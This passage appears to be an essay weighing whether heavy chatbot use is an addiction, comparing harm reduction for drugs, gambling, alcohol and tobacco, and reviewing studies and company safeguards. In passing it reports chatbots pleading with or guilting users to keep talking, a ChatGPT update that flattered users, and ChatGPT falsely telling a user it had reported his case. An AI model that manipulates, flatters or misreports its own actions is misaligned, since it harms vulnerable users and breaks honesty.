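Some chatbot users clearly describe these symptoms, including the Reddit users who were preoccupied with a chatbot or had tried and failed to cut down. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* argues that chatbots also share features with established behavioural addictions. They are always available, respond quickly and personally, and carry little risk of rejection.

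Some surveys produce high estimates of AI dependence. Vasiliu cites a study that classed 17% of a group of Chinese adolescents as dependent on AI, and 24% a semester later. In a survey of 248 students in Zimbabwe, about a third showed addictive patterns of use. Shen and colleagues add that leaving real problems undiagnosed also hurts people. An insurer might, for example, be more willing to pay for therapy if the disorder were recognised.

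#### The case against it

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that nobody should call a behaviour addictive without convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning. They conclude that research on ChatGPT does not provide this evidence, and point out that researchers modelled their questionnaires on criteria for drug addiction. Vasiliu is more open to the idea of problematic use but sees the same risk of circular reasoning. If a questionnaire covers only symptoms of addiction, a high score will look like addiction whatever the cause.

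The Reddit study has a similar weakness. Shen and colleagues searched for posts containing words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", and looked for accounts that fit existing definitions of behavioural addiction, so they were very likely to find its symptoms. The posts show that some people have these symptoms, but not that the symptoms form a distinct disorder.

Another way to test for addiction is to ask how much money people would need to give something up. In *Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence*, Robayo-Pinzon, Rojas-Berrio and colleagues (2025) asked 420 students in Bogotá to choose between using AI for one to four weeks and receiving up to 100,000 pesos (about $24) to go without it for that time. Students' dependence scores had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the amount they required. The choices were hypothetical and the average dependence score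 was low, so the sample may have included few people with serious problems. But if the questionnaire measured anything like craving, some link should have appeared.

Researchers also disagree about whether using a behaviour to cope can count as an addiction. In 2017 Daniel Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues proposed that it should not, and that a behaviour should also not count if another disorder explains it better. Under this definition, many people who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely or depressed would not be considered addicted. The Chinese study fits this view, because anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse.

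Griffiths objected that many people drink or take drugs to cope, so a rule that excludes coping would also exclude much of what people already call addiction. He has a point, since someone who starts drinking out of grief can still become an alcoholic. But the reason for the behaviour affects what will help, because treating only the drinking would leave the grief untreated.

#### The Impram and Szabo review

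In 2026 Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues published a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that compared these labels with what researchers had measured. Dolan reports that the review covered 12 studies of robots and chatbots from 2010 to 2025, including two that had not been peer-reviewed.

The reviewers applied strict definitions of attachment and problematic use. In attachment theory, people who are attached to someone want to stay close to them, turn to them in distress, feel secure enough with them to explore the world, and suffer when they are apart. Problematic use involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. The 12 studies showed that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots. They did not show attachment in this strict sense, a distinct addiction, or a single path from warm feelings to a disorder.

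The review does not rule out addiction in some chatbot users. It covers only twelve studies, and the reviewers do not claim that the set is complete. The records of their original search were lost, so they had to recheck every study. The review also does not cover the trials published in 2026. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found mild distress at separation, which is one of the four signs of attachment.

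Other reviewers have also found the evidence weak. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) graded 22 empirical studies by the strength of their evidence and put 16 in a lower category and six in a moderate one. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of research on people whose AI companions changed or disappeared, concludes that the evidence does not establish that emotional dependence on AI is a clinical disorder.

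A minority of users probably have something resembling gaming disorder. Calling all heavy reliance an addiction would be a mistake, because it would group a letting agent who no longer checks her letters with a student who can't stop using chatbots.

### Why harm reduction does not need the diagnosis

A needle exchange does not need to check whether its visitors meet the criteria for addiction, because someone injecting for the first time can catch HIV from a shared syringe just as a long-term user can. Similarly, a student who talks to a chatbot until three in the morning loses a night's sleep whether or not she is addicted, and the company can stop its chatbot from pleading with her to stay without knowing which is true.

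The diagnosis matters more for treatment, because a clinician needs to know whether chatbot use is the main problem or a response to depression. Vasiliu found no evidence-based treatment for problematic chatbot use. The diagnosis may also matter in court. Florida accuses OpenAI of failing to disclose a risk of behavioural addiction, and OpenAI could cite the Impram and Szabo review in reply.

Part of the objection still applies. Harm reduction doesn't require proof of addiction, but it does require some harm to reduce, and much of the evidence of harm from chatbots consists of small effects or people's own accounts. When harm is this uncertain, cheap and unobtrusive measures are much easier to justify than expensive or restrictive ones.

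### What is different about the product?

Needle exchange works because a clean syringe protects users from HIV without requiring them to give up heroin. Gambling is harder to make safe because much of the harm comes from losing money, which is part of gambling. Most harm reduction tools for gambling therefore try to reduce how much people bet.

Chatbots can cause harm through features users don't need and through the conversations they value. A company can remove a chatbot's pleas to stay without changing the rest of the conversation, much as a clean syringe prevents infection without changing the drug. But if a widower stops phoning his sister because he has already told his companion chatbot about his day, the harm comes from the conversation he values. Smith and colleagues cite a survey of 123 Replika users in which people who rated their relationship with the chatbot more highly also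 showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. If the comfort and the dependence have the same source, redesigning the chatbot is unlikely to prevent harm as effectively as a clean syringe does.

#### Practical uses

Most people use general-purpose chatbots for practical tasks. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information and writing made up about 77% of use, while relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages. A tax on every message or a cap on everyone's hours would therefore mainly affect people doing homework or writing letters. The trial of a two-week break from AI suggested that even practical use may leave people slightly lonelier.

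The practical uses of chatbots also make abstinence less realistic, which strengthens the case for harm reduction. Binge eating may be a better comparison than heroin, because nobody can give up food, so treatment aims at regular meals.

The range of uses also makes "chatbot addiction" a vague term. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* notes that researchers have long argued over whether people with "internet addiction" depend on the internet itself or on particular activities, such as gaming. The same question arises about someone who uses one chatbot for both coding and role-play.

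#### No standard dose

A standard drink contains a fixed amount of alcohol, and every bet is for a set amount of money. An hour with a chatbot is not a comparable unit, which is one reason nobody can yet justify a limit on hours of use.

In the Bogotá study, students who used AI for two to three hours a day had higher dependence scores than those who used it less. But students who used it for four hours or more did not score significantly higher than the lightest users. Only about 43 students used it that much, so chance may explain the result. Even so, the study is a poor basis for limiting hours of chatbot use the way some rules limit stakes on slot machines, and rules on chatbot features are easier to defend.

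#### A product that adapts and changes

A chatbot also adapts to its user. The same model can be a writing tool for one person and play a jealous lover for another, depending on what they ask of it. A safety test on typical users could easily miss the people the chatbot harms. But adapting can also protect people. A chatbot could stop agreeing with a user who seems to be losing touch with reality, and respond to everyone else as before.

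Companies can change a chatbot after people have started using it, whereas a brewer can't weaken the beer already in someone's fridge. This makes harm reduction much easier. When OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update that had made ChatGPT flatter users, it protected people who would never have changed the settings themselves. However, a company can't recall a model that people run on their own computers.

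The same power lets a company make a chatbot clingier as quickly as it can make it less clingy, and evidence that one version is safe may not apply to the next. Abrupt changes can also hurt attached users. Harvard D3, a research institute, reports Julian De Freitas's view that attachment to an AI companion may become dysfunctional when the companion responds inconsistently. A user who knows nothing about model updates could see a sudden change of personality as that kind of inconsistency.

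#### A product that can offer help

Unlike a syringe, a chatbot can direct someone to a clinic at the moment they need one. This is an advantage over drug services, which first have to find the people they want to help. Vasiliu mentions proposals to use chatbots alongside psychotherapy for people with drug problems.

However, the chatbot may give that help badly, as ChatGPT did when it falsely told Allan Brooks that it had reported his case. And if someone already relies on a chatbot too much, long conversations with it about cutting down could make the problem worse. It may help that person most by putting them in touch with a human.

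### Legal products and large companies

Drug laws cause or worsen some of the harms that drug services try to reduce. Street heroin has no label, so buyers cannot know its strength. People have a reason to share syringes where carrying one can lead to arrest. Someone whose friend has overdosed may be afraid to call an ambulance in case the police come too. An adult who uses ChatGPT faces none of this, though a ban for teenagers might give teenagers a similar reason to hide their use.

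People who used drugs also built many of the services themselves. The Amsterdam drug users' union was an early example. In Vancouver, members of a drug users' network helped run an unsanctioned injection room in 2003, months before the official site opened. These groups could reach people who distrusted officials, and they had their own views on which harms mattered most.

Chatbot users have had much less influence over the measures meant to protect them. They have formed support groups such as the Human Line, but most safeguards come from companies and legislators. The #keep4o campaign showed that users can organise, though they wanted to bring back a product rather than make one safer. Heavy users could still help decide, for instance, which farewell messages count as manipulative.

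Gambling, alcohol and tobacco are closer comparisons to chatbots than heroin is, because large companies sell all three legally and can fund advertising and lobbying. Alcohol is probably closest in its balance of benefit and harm, since many people enjoy it without serious trouble and a minority suffer badly. Cigarettes have no safe level of use, so a government can reasonably hope that everyone will stop smoking, but few people want everyone to stop using chatbots.

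But tobacco is a useful warning about products marketed as safer. Tobacco companies sold "light" cigarettes that produced less tar when a machine smoked them. Real smokers inhaled more deeply, took more puffs or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, and were no safer. A chatbot that does well in simulated conversations could similarly fail to make real users safer if they respond by talking for longer or asking it to be warmer.

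### Do wellbeing tools serve the companies?

Critics of responsible gambling argue that it shifted blame from gambling companies to their customers. U.S. Right to Know's *Gambling industry copies Big Tobacco’s playbook to downplay harms and avoid regulation* (2025) describes a *BMJ* study in which May van Schalkwyk and colleagues found that the gambling industry had adopted tactics from tobacco companies. These included funding research and presenting the industry as a partner in health policy.

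Four large British gambling companies set up the Senet Group in 2014 to oversee promises to limit some of their advertising. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues argue that the group mainly served the industry, by concentrating on individual responsibility. Philip Newall and colleagues later tested the Senet Group's best-known slogan, "When the fun stops, stop", in experiments and found no evidence that it reduced betting.

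The industry also funded GambleAware, a charity that paid for treatment, research and public information. GambleAware maintained that its donors had no say in its work. Van Schalkwyk's concern is broader and includes who does the research and which questions they ask. U.S. Right to Know is a campaigning organisation, and the researchers want much tighter controls on gambling. Still, a charity that depends on voluntary donations from an industry has an obvious reason not to upset it.

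Supporters of responsible gambling reasonably answer that adults do make choices, and some want help keeping to them. A deposit limit that helps one gambler in twenty is better than no limit. The problem arises when companies offer such tools as a reason not to change the product, and governments accept that reason.

Some chatbot safeguards repeat this pattern more than others.

| Measure | Who has to act | Does it repeat the pattern? |
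|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's break prompts | The user | Yes |
| Quiet hours in ChatGPT's parental controls | Parents | Mostly |
| Training a chatbot not to encourage exclusive relationships | The company | No, but the company also writes and marks the test |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s | The company | No |

Break prompts are the clearest case. They leave the decision to a user who may be half asleep, and nobody has published evidence that they work. OpenAI cited them in its defense against the lawsuits from eight states. Gambling companies can cite deposit limits in the same way, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI introduced break prompts as a legal defense.

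The companies also control much of the evidence. OpenAI's researchers helped run the first large trial of ChatGPT and emotional dependence, and Anthropic's researchers analysed the conversations with Claude. Both studies reported some unfavourable findings, as the first linked heavier use to loneliness and the second found users who regretted following Claude's advice. But outsiders could not have done the Claude study without Anthropic's permission, and a company can stop such research when the results become inconvenient.

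Calling heavy chatbot use an addiction can make it look like a weakness in the user, or it can draw attention to the product. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), for example, suggests in its account of the study by Shen and colleagues that chatbot design could be partly to blame.

### Does public health language turn attachment into an illness?

A campaign against harmful chatbots could also make ordinary fondness look like a disease. Diel and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% had questionnaire scores indicating light to moderate dependence. If three-quarters of users count as dependent, researchers can't use the label to distinguish users in trouble from satisfied ones.

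Businesses have already begun to use the label "addiction". UKAT's *What Is AI Addiction?* offers rehab programmes to readers whose relationship with AI has started to feel unmanageable. Its references include the paper by Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues, which warns against the label and unnecessary treatment.

Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues also point out that new technologies have often caused moral panics. In 1941 the American doctor Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on film and radio, a claim that now looks absurd. But people were right to worry about cigarettes and slot machines, so past false alarms cannot settle whether worries about chatbots are justified.

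The addiction label can do harm even when the worry is justified. Drug users who expect contempt from a clinic tend to stay away, which is one reason harm reduction services try not to judge them. Many young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice already tell nobody about it. If a widower hears that his evening conversations with a chatbot are a symptom of addiction, he may hide them from his sister, who would be the first to notice if they became excessive.

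*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* suggests a better dividing line. It accepts that a bond with an AI can support a person's life, and treats the bond as a concern when someone repeatedly struggles to adapt it and suffers as a result. By this standard, the widower's half-hour each evening would not be a concern in itself, but losing sleep every time the service goes down could be. Nobody has yet shown that this distinction predicts who will come to harm.

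The charge of paternalism is a separate objection, because it applies even when a habit does harm. An adult may know that his companion chatbot takes up time he could spend with other people and still prefer it. A company or a government is poorly placed to tell him that he is wrong. This is a strong argument against capping his hours or making the chatbot nag him to see his friends.

It is a weak argument against rules on what companies do to keep the widower talking. Few people choose a companion because it makes them feel guilty for saying goodbye, and banning that tactic would leave him free to talk all night. The difficult cases are features that people want but that may harm them, such as a companion that says it loves its user. A company could leave that feature off until an adult asks for it. Some users would find this patronising, but they would only have to make one decision, and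 people who came for help with a letter would not get declarations of love they didn't want.
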